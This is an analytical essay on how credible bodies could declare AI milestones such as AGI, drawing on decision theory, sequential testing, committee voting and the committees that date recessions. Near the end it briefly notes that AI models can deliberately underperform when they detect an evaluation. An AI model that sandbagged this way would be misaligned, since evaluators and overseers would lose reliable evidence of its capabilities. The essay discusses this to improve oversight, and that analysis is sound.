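# Designing credible institutions to declare that an AI milestone has been crossed

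## What declaring a milestone involves

An AI milestone is a stated level of capability or effect that an AI system either has or has not reached. The most famous is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive ability, although definitions differ and a system can meet one and not another. Other milestones concern danger, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human guidance. To declare a milestone is to rule that a system has crossed it. Anyone can say this has happened, but the ruling matters when people with opposed interests treat it as settling the question. A declaring body is a person, committee or authority whose rulings are treated this way. Such bodies exist for recessions, famines and international health emergencies, but there was none for AGI in September 2026, when two of the AI industry's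 best-known executives said it had arrived.

### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era," but the rest of his remarks to reporters were more guarded. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, relays similar remarks from the Washington Post, in which Brockman said that readers should decide for themselves and added, "I think we're there."

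Someone also asked Brockman directly whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces his answer from the technology site The New Stack. Brockman did not say yes or no. He replied that no contractual trigger depended on the term any longer, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

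Brockman was even less precise in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. According to a Chinese-language account by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one might clear most people's bar for AGI, and that in a sense the AGI era had already begun.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", in a post that also mentioned the roughly 100,000 Nvidia processors behind the model and the 400,000 due to come online next. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*, compares the post with Nvidia's earnings call eleven days earlier, when Huang said that for many tasks AGI was already here and that all such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". He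 had also declared AGI in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Brockman could have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Franzen (2026) quotes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI also left GDPval, its own benchmark for economically valuable work, out of the launch materials.

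Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, and most other reporters correctly called Huang's post a declaration. They disagreed about OpenAI. Constantin wrote that Brockman had told reporters Astra qualifies as AGI. Franzen attributed a softer claim to the company, that Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, described OpenAI's position as being that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Gizmodo described OpenAI as "not quite declaring AGI" but coming about as close as it could. The launch post itself, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with a claim about rank, that Astra is the most intelligent and best-aligned model in the world.

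Perhaps none of these reporters made a mistake. Brockman voiced a personal belief at a company event and sidestepped the question about a formal declaration. Whether that counts as a declaration by OpenAI depends on who may speak for the company and in what form, and Brockman pointed to no rule about either. A declaration of AGI has no agreed form, unlike a criminal conviction, which everyone can distinguish from a judge's remark over dinner that the accused is guilty.

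### Why someone has to rule

It is reasonable to question whether declaring a milestone is worthwhile. Musser observes that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but still lacks essential faculties by others. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed the idea of AGI before companies took it up, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Huang's word "senseless" reflects a similar doubt. If there is no natural line, an institution seems to have no real event to date.

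Many useful lines are arbitrary. A person's judgment doesn't suddenly change on their eighteenth birthday, but contract law still needs an age of majority. People can leave a word's meaning open until something depends on it. Once they write the word into a document that governs payments or restricts a product, someone has to decide whether it applies. A trigger is the part of the document that ties an action to a finding, and triggers that refer to AI now exist in several places.

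Declaring a milestone can have contractual consequences. OpenAI and Microsoft once made AGI a trigger in their partnership, so a finding that it had been reached would have changed both companies' rights.

Company safety policies contain another sort, the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a system reaches a stated level of danger. OpenAI's policy has a "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Fried, a model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI announced that Astra could reach the level, slowed the release to add safety testing, and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. In the same week, it made a separate announcement about Astra and AGI without applying a threshold or accepting any delay or restriction as a result.

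A legal trigger may be easy to observe. Constantin notes that the European Commission can use its own powers to evaluate a model only once the model is on the market. Anyone can see whether a product is on sale, so that trigger hardly needs a ruling. If a statute gave the Commission the same powers as soon as a model became dangerous, somebody would have to determine that it had. The United States reviewed Astra before release, and Brockman told reporters that the government asked for no changes. But the review is voluntary and its terms expressly disclaim any advance clearance, so the government's response was not a finding about how dangerous Astra was.

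Forecasts also need someone to judge whether they came true. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality in AI. The AGI Society lists their test among the many that researchers have proposed. The test is more definite than most, but someone still has to watch the attempts and decide which ones succeeded.

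### The terms, in one example

A hypothetical case illustrates the parts of a declaration. A hospital buys an AI system that reads chest X-rays, but a radiologist still reads every image again. The hospital and the developer agree that once the system reads X-rays as well as a radiologist does, the hospital will drop the second reading and pay a higher fee. The developer wants this to happen soon. The hospital is in less of a hurry because it will pay more and take the blame for missed tumours. They ask a panel of three doctors, the declaring body, to decide when the system has met the standard.

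The *milestone* is reading chest X-rays as well as a radiologist. Nobody can apply that as it stands, because it doesn't specify which radiologist or whose patients. The contract therefore needs a *criterion*, the condition that must hold for the milestone to count as crossed. For example, the criterion could be that over three months of the hospital's own patients, the system misses no more tumours than the median radiologist on the staff. Checking this takes a long time because the panel has to wait to learn which patients had tumours. In the meantime, it may look at an *indicator*, a measurement that serves as evidence that the criterion holds, such as a score on 1,000 archived images. The score is cheap and quick to obtain, but it can mislead. If the developer had trained the system on some of those images, a high score would be weak evidence of how well it would read next month's X-rays.

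When the panel finds that the system meets the criterion, it makes a *determination*, which is a finding of fact. The *response* is what the hospital then does. This contract contains a *trigger*, so the fee rises and the second reading stops with no further decision. If the parties had left the trigger out, the panel would have reported how well the system reads, and the hospital's managers would have decided separately what to do about it. The trigger gives a doctor on the panel who thinks the system is good enough, but dreads the end of the second reading, a reason to vote no. If she does, the ruling no longer shows how good the system is.

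The *lag* is the time between the crossing of a milestone and its announcement. If the system reached the required level in March and the panel announced it in September, the lag is six months.

The panel can also make two kinds of error. It makes a *false declaration* if it rules that the system has crossed the milestone when it has not. The hospital then drops the second reading too early, and patients go home with tumours that a radiologist would have caught. It makes a *missed declaration* if the system has crossed the milestone and the panel fails to say so, or says so too late. Radiologists then carry out needless checks while the developer waits for its money. Because the two errors harm different people, the hospital and the developer would want the panel to use different standards of proof even if both were honest.

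### Five questions for any declaring body

The same five questions apply to the panel of doctors, a committee of economists, and an executive who posts on X. The September claims are a useful first test because they fail on so many of the questions.

1. What are its criteria? It matters who wrote them, whether they did so before the event, and how much they leave to judgment. Brockman and Huang stated none. With no criterion in place, nothing stopped Huang from declaring the same arrival twice in six months.

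2. How long is the lag? Some of it comes from waiting for data, some from deliberation, and some from reluctance. For the September claims nobody can measure it, since Brockman himself allowed that the crossing might have come with an earlier model or might come with a later one.

3. Who has a conflict of interest? A member may gain from a yes or from a no, and so may whoever pays the members. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of about $96 billion, of which $89 billion came from data centres, and Huang's post named the product those data centres buy. That does not make him wrong. It does mean that his saying so is weak evidence, because he had reason to say it in either case.

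4. Where does its legitimacy come from? Put less grandly, why would the side that loses accept the result?

5. What are the consequences of its ruling? The answer covers both what follows and whether it follows automatically. After the September claims nothing did. Siegler's view is that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI now has no downside in using it as one.

The answers affect each other. If a large payment depends on a ruling, the parties will fight harder over who sits on the panel. Removing every consequence would end the fighting, but it would also remove much of the reason to be careful. Brockman's reply at the briefing fits this pattern, since he answered a question about a formal declaration by observing that no contract depended on it.

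### Three sources of legitimacy

People may accept a ruling they dislike for different reasons. One is representation, as when the hospital and the developer each chose a member of the panel and perhaps a patients' group chose the third. Another is procedure, if the panel published its criterion beforehand, heard evidence from both sides, gave written reasons and allowed an appeal. A third is the panel's record. If it has ruled on twenty earlier systems, and what later happened to patients mostly bore out those rulings, a developer may accept the next one without caring much who the members are.

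A body strong in one of these can be weak in another. Including representatives also brings in their conflicts of interest. Hearings and appeals delay the declaration. In AI, openness can make a test easier to game, because a developer who knows exactly which images the panel will use can tune the system to them.

A track record is the hardest of the three to get. A new body has none, so at first it has to rely on who its members are and how they work. To build one, it has to make rulings that somebody can later check. The X-ray panel will eventually learn which patients had tumours. A body that ruled on AGI might make that ruling only once, and it might have no comparable fact to check it against unless its criterion referred to something observable.

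### Evidence about a body that does not yet exist

Nobody can observe how a future declaring body for AI would perform, so the evidence has to come from its neighbours.

Given how much harm each kind of error would do, theory can show how much proof a body should demand and when waiting for more is worth the delay. It cannot determine how great those harms would be or establish that real committee members behave as modeled.

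The bodies that declare recessions, health emergencies, famines and credit defaults have ruled under pressure, and their records show how long they took, who objected and whether the objectors accepted the ruling anyway. They are an imperfect guide to declaring AI milestones, because a developer can train a model to pass or fail a test, whereas nobody builds an economy to pass or fail a test for recession. The bodies with long records are also the ones that survived, and those that failed are harder to study.

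Tests of AI systems help show whether any indicator is reliable enough to support a ruling. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on one well-known test, depending on the software that connected it to the test. Better testing might narrow a gap like that, but people would still have to choose a definition of AGI based on what the ruling is for.

AI companies' declarations about their own systems are the closest precedents in subject. There are few of them, and the company has usually decided for itself whether its system crossed the threshold. They can show a good deal about how developers interpret their own thresholds when a launch is pending, but much less about how an outsider would interpret them.

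Laws, bills and proposals show what their drafters think the opposing sides could accept. A close reading can also reveal a criterion that nobody could apply or a trigger that nobody is assigned to invoke. Most have not yet produced a contested ruling, so they offer little evidence on whether the losing side would comply.

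## What theory says about when and how to declare

A declaring body can rarely be certain that a system has crossed a milestone, so it has to choose between ruling on the evidence it has and waiting for more. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a rule for how probable a crossing should be before the body declares it.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the system has crossed the milestone. If the body declares, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the false declaration costs C_false. If it doesn't declare, it is wrong with probability *p*, and the missed declaration costs C_missed. On average, declaring is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_false is less than *p* × C_missed. Rearranging gives the rule:

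declare when *p* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

The cutoff depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10%, and the body should declare above that level even if it thinks the crossing probably hasn't happened. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that blocks a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. The same formula appears in medicine. Under the classic rule, described in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick person and H is the harm of treating a healthy one.

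Suppose a body thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model can break into well-defended networks without guidance. On the body's test, 80% of models with this ability pass, as do 10% of models without it. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have the ability and 40 of them pass. The other 950 lack it, and 95 of them pass. A model that passes therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of having the ability, or about 30%. If it also passes a second, independent test with the same pass rates, the probability rises to about 77%.

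A body that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm declares after the first pass, because 30% is above its 10% cutoff. A body that weighs the two errors equally waits for the second pass. One that considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss needs 90%, so it waits for a third pass, which brings the probability to 96%. The three bodies declare at different times even though they have all read the same results correctly. Such differences are likely in practice, because *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some stakeholders will tolerate false positives from an AI threshold more readily than others.

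The starting probability also matters. If the body had started at 20% instead of 5%, one pass would have raised its estimate to 67%, enough for a body that weighs the errors equally to declare.

It is easy to get the costs wrong. Elkan found a mistake in a published set of German credit data, which put the cost of rejecting a good customer at 1 and the cost of rejecting a bad one at 0. The two costs should be equal, because a bank that turns someone away has the same amount of money whether or not that person would have repaid. A declaring body could make a similar mistake. Suppose that restricting a model costs $2 billion in lost sales, while leaving a dangerous one unrestricted does $12 billion of harm. C_missed should be $10 billion, because a correct declaration would also have cost $2 billion in sales. The right cutoff is therefore 17%, but setting C_missed at $12 billion would lower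 it to 14%.

Deciding that a system has *not* crossed a milestone also takes evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the cost rule to safety tests in which a model gives no harmful answers. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay, this clean result has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100 to justify release. If an unsafe model answers one prompt in 100 harmfully and an acceptable model does so half as often, this takes 915 prompts. If the unsafe model's rate is one in 10,000, and the acceptable model's is again half that, it takes 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so for rare dangers a clean result on any of them should barely change the regulator's odds.

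### Lag as a choice about errors

The cost rule assumes that the body must decide now, but usually it can order another test. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to handle this option. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how the problem arose. The US Navy normally compared two projectile designs by firing a fixed number of rounds, such as 1,000, and counting which did better. A captain objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer much sooner. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, then government analysts, couldn't turn the objection into a method, so they took it to Wald.

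In Wald's model, a decision-maker incurs a loss for each kind of error and for each further observation. The best policy has two cutoffs. The body declares a crossing when the evidence for one is above the upper cutoff, rules that none has happened when it is below the lower cutoff, and keeps testing in between. When the loss per observation rises, the cutoffs move closer together, so the body decides sooner and is wrong more often. Wald published this test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948), Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

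The hacking test from the earlier example shows how the cutoff affects the lag. Suppose the body runs the test every month, the results are independent, and the body declares after a certain number of passes in a row.

| Passes in a row required | Average time to a false declaration, if the model lacks the ability | Average lag, if the model has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 1.3 months |
| 2 | 110 months (9 years) | 2.8 months |
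| 3 | 1,110 months (over 90 years) | 4.8 months |

Requiring a second pass adds about seven weeks to the lag and makes false declarations eleven times rarer. An institution may therefore choose a long lag for the sake of accuracy, as the committees that date recessions do. Waiting is more harmful if the model is already on sale and the ability is dangerous, because every extra month of testing is a month without protection.

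Repeated testing also makes a false declaration more likely unless the body corrects for it. If a model without the ability has a 10% chance of passing each test, it has a 72% chance of passing at least one of twelve. Statisticians have recently extended Wald's work to correct for this. The review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the method as a bet against the claim that nothing has happened, at odds that are fair if the claim is true.

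In the hacking test, the bettor starts with $1. A pass multiplies the money by 8, because a pass is eight times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it. A fail multiplies it by two-ninths, because a fail is two-ninths as likely. If the model lacks the ability, the bettor breaks even on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A body that waits for $20 before declaring therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever making a false declaration about that model, however often it tests. Two passes at the start are enough, since they turn $1 into $64. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), a bet of this kind is equivalent to Wald's test without the lower cutoff. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies this approach to AI audits.

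The guarantee assumes that the truth stays the same throughout, but developers update AI models. After twelve fails in a row, the bettor is almost broke. If an update then gave the model the ability, the bettor would need eleven straight passes to reach $20. The body would do better to start a new bet with each version, but then the 5% risk applies to each version separately.

### Fixed rules and judgement

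A body can commit in advance to a test and a cutoff, or its members can judge each case as it comes. Fixed rules let developers and their customers plan. They also help the body resist pressure, because there is little point in lobbying people who have no discretion. Kaur recommends that evaluators register their decision criteria before anyone decides on a release, so that nobody can reinterpret the results afterwards.

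But a developer can plan for the test too. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the hacking example, a pass was good evidence because only 10% of models without the ability passed. If developers train their models on similar questions and that figure rises to 40%, a pass raises the probability from 5% to just under 10%, instead of to 30%. Even the body that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should no longer declare after a pass.

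A developer who expects a pass to bring restrictions would rather its model fail. If the developer tests half-heartedly, so that only 20% of models with the ability pass, a fail lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 5% to 4.5%. A fail on an honest test would have lowered it to about 1%.

Fixed criteria also go out of date. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate AI risks. Participants worried about gaming and about saturation, where most new models score near the top of a test and it can no longer tell them apart. They generally agreed that risk estimates should be revised when there is substantive new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule.

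Judgement adapts more easily, but outsiders may struggle to tell whether the members have changed their minds about the system or about the standard. A vague written criterion has the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies a real concern but doesn't specify how much help is too much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes replacing such phrases with estimates of expected harm for misuse, while *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes explicit probabilities.

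A body may be able to get some of the benefits of both. It could publish a fixed criterion but keep the test questions secret and replace them between models. It could also promise that any change to the criterion will apply only to models that nobody has submitted yet.

### How much a committee helps

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic argument for letting a group decide. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and members err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. When each member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three members and 90% with nine. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right less often than a single member.

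Committee members who have all read the same test report are unlikely to judge independently. Suppose the report is misleading one time in five, and every member is wrong when it is. When the report is sound, each member is right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. But a majority of nine is now right only 80% of the time, and a committee of a hundred would be no better. Kaur makes a related correction for test questions. If 25 questions come from one template and their results have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as seven independent questions. A second test by a different team may therefore be more useful than several extra committee members.

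Shared interests can do even more damage. In the example of nine independent members, if two will instead vote yes whatever the evidence because their employers would profit, the chance of a false declaration when the system has not crossed the milestone rises from 10% to 35%.

One possible remedy is to require seven votes out of nine. If members are independent and honest, this cuts the chance of a false declaration to 0.4%, but the committee then misses 54% of real crossings. A committee should therefore adopt a supermajority rule only if it believes false declarations are much worse than missed ones.

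The committee also has to decide whether to vote on each condition for a milestone separately or directly on whether the milestone has been crossed. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, for example, combines two conditions, autonomy and outperforming humans at most valuable work. Suppose Ana thinks a system meets both, Ben thinks it is autonomous but doesn't outperform humans, and Chloe thinks the reverse. Each condition gets two of the three votes, so if they vote on the conditions, the committee declares AGI. If they vote directly on whether the system is AGI, only Ana says yes and the committee rejects it. This is called the doctrinal paradox, and more evidence or better members won't necessarily remove it. The committee should choose how to vote before it knows whom each method would favour.

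### Separating the determination from the response

The cost rule combines a probability with a judgement about how bad each error would be. Technical experts may be good at estimating the probability, but they have no special authority over that judgement. This is a strong reason to separate deciding whether a milestone has been crossed from deciding how to respond. If experts report a 77% probability that it has been crossed, a government and a company can each respond according to what they stand to lose.

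Jackson and colleagues add a practical reason. Using the same risk model to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold and to choose safeguards can distort the answers. Analysts need a model that is clear about cases near the threshold for the first task, and one that traces how harm comes about for the second.

Separation works better for some milestones than others. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the medical version of the cost rule assumes that the probability of disease and the consequences are independent. Their example is patients who have had a blood clot and may get another. Doctors diagnose a recurrence by finding a new clot, but the new clot is also the harm they want to prevent, so the usual calculation counts it twice. A milestone such as "able to cause catastrophic harm" creates a similar problem, because deciding whether a system has reached it involves judging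 how bad the consequences would be. A criterion about what the system can do leaves more of that judgement for later.

Even then, a yes-or-no ruling needs a cutoff, and any cutoff implies some view of how harmful each kind of error would be. The people responsible for the response could choose the cutoff in advance, as a legal system sets the standard of proof and leaves the jury to apply it.

The main objection to separating findings from decisions is that members will know what follows from their findings either way. A doctor who dreads the end of the second X-ray reading will dread it even if a hospital manager signs the order. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already has this separation, since it assesses climate science and leaves policy to governments. Yet participants in the workshop said that its need for consensus has made it vulnerable to political pressure,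 and that it has historically understated the pace of climate change. Their remarks are not a controlled comparison, and the IPCC might have come under more pressure if its findings had imposed policies directly. Even so, separation alone is unlikely to protect a body. Publishing the probability and the reasons for it would at least make biased findings easier to spot.

Automatic triggers remove most of the separation. If $10 billion depends on a ruling, a party that can shift the chance of a favourable result by one percentage point should be willing to spend up to $100 million to do it. The trigger can also change what an honest body ought to do. Suppose the body's rulings were advisory and it treated a false declaration and a miss as equally harmful. A new law then takes a model off the market whenever the body declares, which makes a false declaration nine times as harmful as a miss.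 The probability the body needs before declaring rises from 50% to 90%, so it waits for a third pass on the same test. A law that forbids any action without a declaration could lower that cutoff by making a miss more harmful.

Automatic triggers make the response depend on one ruling, but people choose them because they don't trust whoever would otherwise decide on the response. A company may sincerely promise to add safeguards and then find reasons to delay them when a launch is a week away. Automating only the first step, such as further testing, would keep part of the commitment while making less depend on one ruling.

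### Where the models fall short

The calculations so far assume that the system either has or hasn't crossed the milestone. For AGI, people may agree on everything the system can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. If a crossing is 90% likely under one definition and 20% likely under another, the average of 55% isn't a sensible probability of AGI. Further tests could move the two figures to 100% and 0% without settling which definition to use. Condorcet's theorem doesn't help either, because it requires one of the two votes to be correct.

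The models also leave out the fact that much of the evidence comes from a developer with a stake in the result. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies this problem for products such as drugs. In its model, the developer chooses the size of each trial and can give up at any point, while the regulator approves the product once the evidence is strong enough and then refunds part of the cost. In simulations based on antibiotic data, this arrangement increased the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard protocols that don't proceed in stages.

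They also describe earlier work on discouraging developers from seeking approval for products they know don't work. Suppose approval is worth $1 billion and a trial costs $50 million. If a useless product has a 10% chance of passing, the expected payoff from a trial is $100 million, so the developer has reason to run it. If the chance is 1%, the expected payoff is $10 million and the trial isn't worth running. A stricter test therefore improves the evidence both by catching more bad products and by deterring developers from submitting others.

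In this model the regulator sees the outcome of every trial, but an AI developer can test in private and submit only the results it likes. That would defeat the betting method because the body would never see the losing bets. Kaur notes that AI models can also deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. The 80% pass rate in the hacking example would then hold only for models that were trying, and a failure by a model that wasn't trying would be very weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

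## Committees that date a change after the fact: recessions and geological epochs

The committee that dates US recessions began work in 1978 and had changed none of its dates by 2025, mostly because it waits before announcing them. It belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, and its rulings are not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* nevertheless describes the committee as the generally recognised arbiter.

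### How the US committee decides

The committee dates the peaks and troughs of economic activity. A peak is the month when activity is highest before a significant decline, and a trough is the month when it is lowest before a sustained rise. A recession is the period between a peak and the next trough. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the decline must be significant (depth), be spread across the economy (diffusion) and last more than a few months (duration). Each condition must hold to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another.

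That flexibility allowed the committee to call the 2020 downturn a recession, even though activity fell for only two months, from February to April, and the shortest earlier recession had lasted six. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021) explains that the committee did so because the fall in employment and production was unprecedented in size and reached the whole economy.

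Members consult six monthly series:

- household income, adjusted for inflation and without government payments such as benefits
- employment, from a survey of employers
- employment, from a survey of households
- consumer spending
- manufacturing and trade sales
- industrial production

The committee has no formula for combining these indicators. In recent decades it has given most weight to income and the employer survey, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*. It also looks at gross domestic product (GDP), which measures output through spending, and gross domestic income, which measures it through earnings, but both come out only quarterly.

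The series often reach their lows in different months. When the committee dated the end of the 2007–09 recession, it listed ten indicators. Five had reached their lowest point in June 2009, one in July, two in October and two in December. An average would have pointed to August, when none was at its low. In NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement September 20, 2010* (2010), the committee explained that it chose June because output grew strongly in the last quarter of 2009, which ruled out a trough in that quarter, and because employment had often recovered late after earlier recessions.

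NBER's president appoints the members of its Business Cycle Dating Committee after consulting the chairs of the committee and of NBER's board. (NBER's *Kristin Forbes Joins Business Cycle Dating Committee* describes the chairs' role as approval.) Eight academic economists made the 2021 decision. Robert Hall chaired the committee for its first 46 years. No member represents a party, employers or unions. Some members have worked for presidents, but they don't date recessions while doing so. The Washington Times (2008) reported that Christina Romer resigned from the committee after Barack Obama chose her to chair the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Her husband, David Romer, was on leave when the committee dated the trough in 2010.

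### Twelve announcements

The committee has announced both ends of six recessions. The table gives each lag in months, from NBER's own list.

| Peak | Announced | Lag | Trough | Announced | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 8 July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 July 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | 22 December 1992 | 21 |
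| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 |
| **Median** | | **7** | **Median** | | **15** |

A government that waited for these announcements before helping the unemployed would usually have acted too late. The recessions of 1990 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced that they had begun. It announced the start of the 2001 recession in the month that recession ended, and the start of the 1980 recession a month before that one ended. It announced the end of the 1980 recession in July 1981, just before the next one started.

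Troughs take longer partly because the committee has to be confident that any new fall in activity would count as a separate recession. In April 2010 it decided that naming a trough would be premature, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement April 12, 2010* (2010). Jeffrey Frankel, then a member, had already written on his blog that the recession was probably over, but he defended the delay (Frankel 2010). He wrote that if the economy fell sharply, the committee might have to treat the fall as part of the same recession and retract the trough. Another member, Robert Gordon, published a dissent.

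The committee needs similar confidence before it announces a peak, but the evidence for a peak usually arrives faster. Romer and Romer (2019), in *NBER Business Cycle Dating*, point out that US unemployment rises in short bursts and falls gradually. A month of steep decline is therefore stronger evidence than a month of slow recovery. The committee did not date the November 2001 trough until July 2003, when GDP was 3.3% above its earlier peak but employment had not begun to recover.

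Official figures also change. In 2010 the committee waited for revised output data published in July and August. The employer survey available then put the low point of employment in December 2009, but later versions moved it to February 2010.

The committee acts as though a false declaration were much worse than a missed one. Frankel described its role as "to be definitive, not to be first".

### Two faster rules

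Journalists often define a recession more simply, as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. Anyone can apply this test, and it leaves no room for favouritism, but it isn't always faster than the committee. Frankel (2008), in *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim Recession*, noted that the US economy had still not had two such quarters when the committee announced, a year after the peak, that a recession had begun. The committee was also faster in 2020, when it announced a recession in June, because the test required the second-quarter GDP figure, which came out at the end of July.

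The rule's bigger weakness is that GDP figures are provisional. In January 2004, *Did recession begin in 2000?* (Gongloff, 2004) reported that GDP had shrunk in each of the first three quarters of 2001. In the figures NBER now uses, the 2001 recession did not include two consecutive quarters of decline. Whether 2001 counts as a recession under the rule therefore depends on when someone applies it.

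The same thing happened in 2022, in a more heated dispute. US GDP fell in the first quarter, and the first estimate for the second quarter, published that July, showed another fall. Republicans said that the country was in recession. A week before the estimate, the White House had argued that two quarters of decline did not define a recession, and its critics accused it of changing the definition to suit itself. But economists had rejected the two-quarter rule long before, and employers were still hiring quickly. *Business Cycle Dating Committee* lists a June 2022 post by Frankel arguing that the coming GDP figure, whatever it was, would not mean a recession. The committee never dated a peak in 2022. In 2024 government statisticians revised the second quarter to a small increase, which removed the two-quarter decline.

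The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule based on unemployment in 2019. It signals a recession when:

average unemployment rate over the last three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points

The Sahm rule is fast because unemployment figures come out every month and change little afterwards. It signaled a recession by early June 2008, about six months before the committee announced one, and again in early May 2020, a month before the committee's announcement.

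In August 2024 the Sahm rule gave what was almost certainly a false alarm. The unemployment rate had been 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average in the previous year was 3.6%, so the gap was 0.53 points. Sahm said at the time that she didn't think a recession had begun. Unemployment had risen partly because immigration was adding job seekers quickly, whereas in past recessions it had risen mainly because employers were cutting jobs. As of October 2025, 15 months after the July figure, NBER's list still showed no new peak, and the committee has never taken more than 12 months to announce one.

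The half-point threshold fitted past recessions well, but it relied on unemployment continuing to rise for the usual reason, and a committee can notice when that reason has changed. Sahm, however, designed the rule to trigger automatic payments to households. An occasional false alarm, which wastes money on a slowdown that isn't a recession, may be worth accepting if it keeps the payments from arriving after a recession has ended.

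Statistical models offer another compromise. The Atlanta Fed notes that nobody can use NBER's procedure to monitor the economy as it changes, but that some models estimate the probability of a recession from current data. Users of these models have to choose what probability counts as a recession.

### The euro-area committee

The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, set up a similar committee for the euro area in 2002 and now runs it jointly with the Euro Area Business Cycle Network (EABCN). The committee dates quarters instead of months, and it is slower than its US counterpart. It announced its peaks of 2008, 2011 and 2019 nine to 13 months after the end of the quarter, and the corresponding troughs after 15, 30 and 16 months, going by the announcement dates in EABCN's *European data sources*. The 30-month lag followed a mild recession and a weak recovery, and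 the committee declined at two meetings to call the trough before announcing it.

Waiting has also saved the committee from mistakes. In June 2023, after two quarters of slightly negative growth, it declined to declare a recession because employment was still growing and unemployment was at a record low. By November, the revised data no longer showed two quarters of decline, according to EABCN's *Latest News*. The committee also declared no recession when data for 2001 and 2003 appeared to show falling activity, and later revisions removed the falls, according to EABCN's *How does the Committee Define a Business Cycle?*

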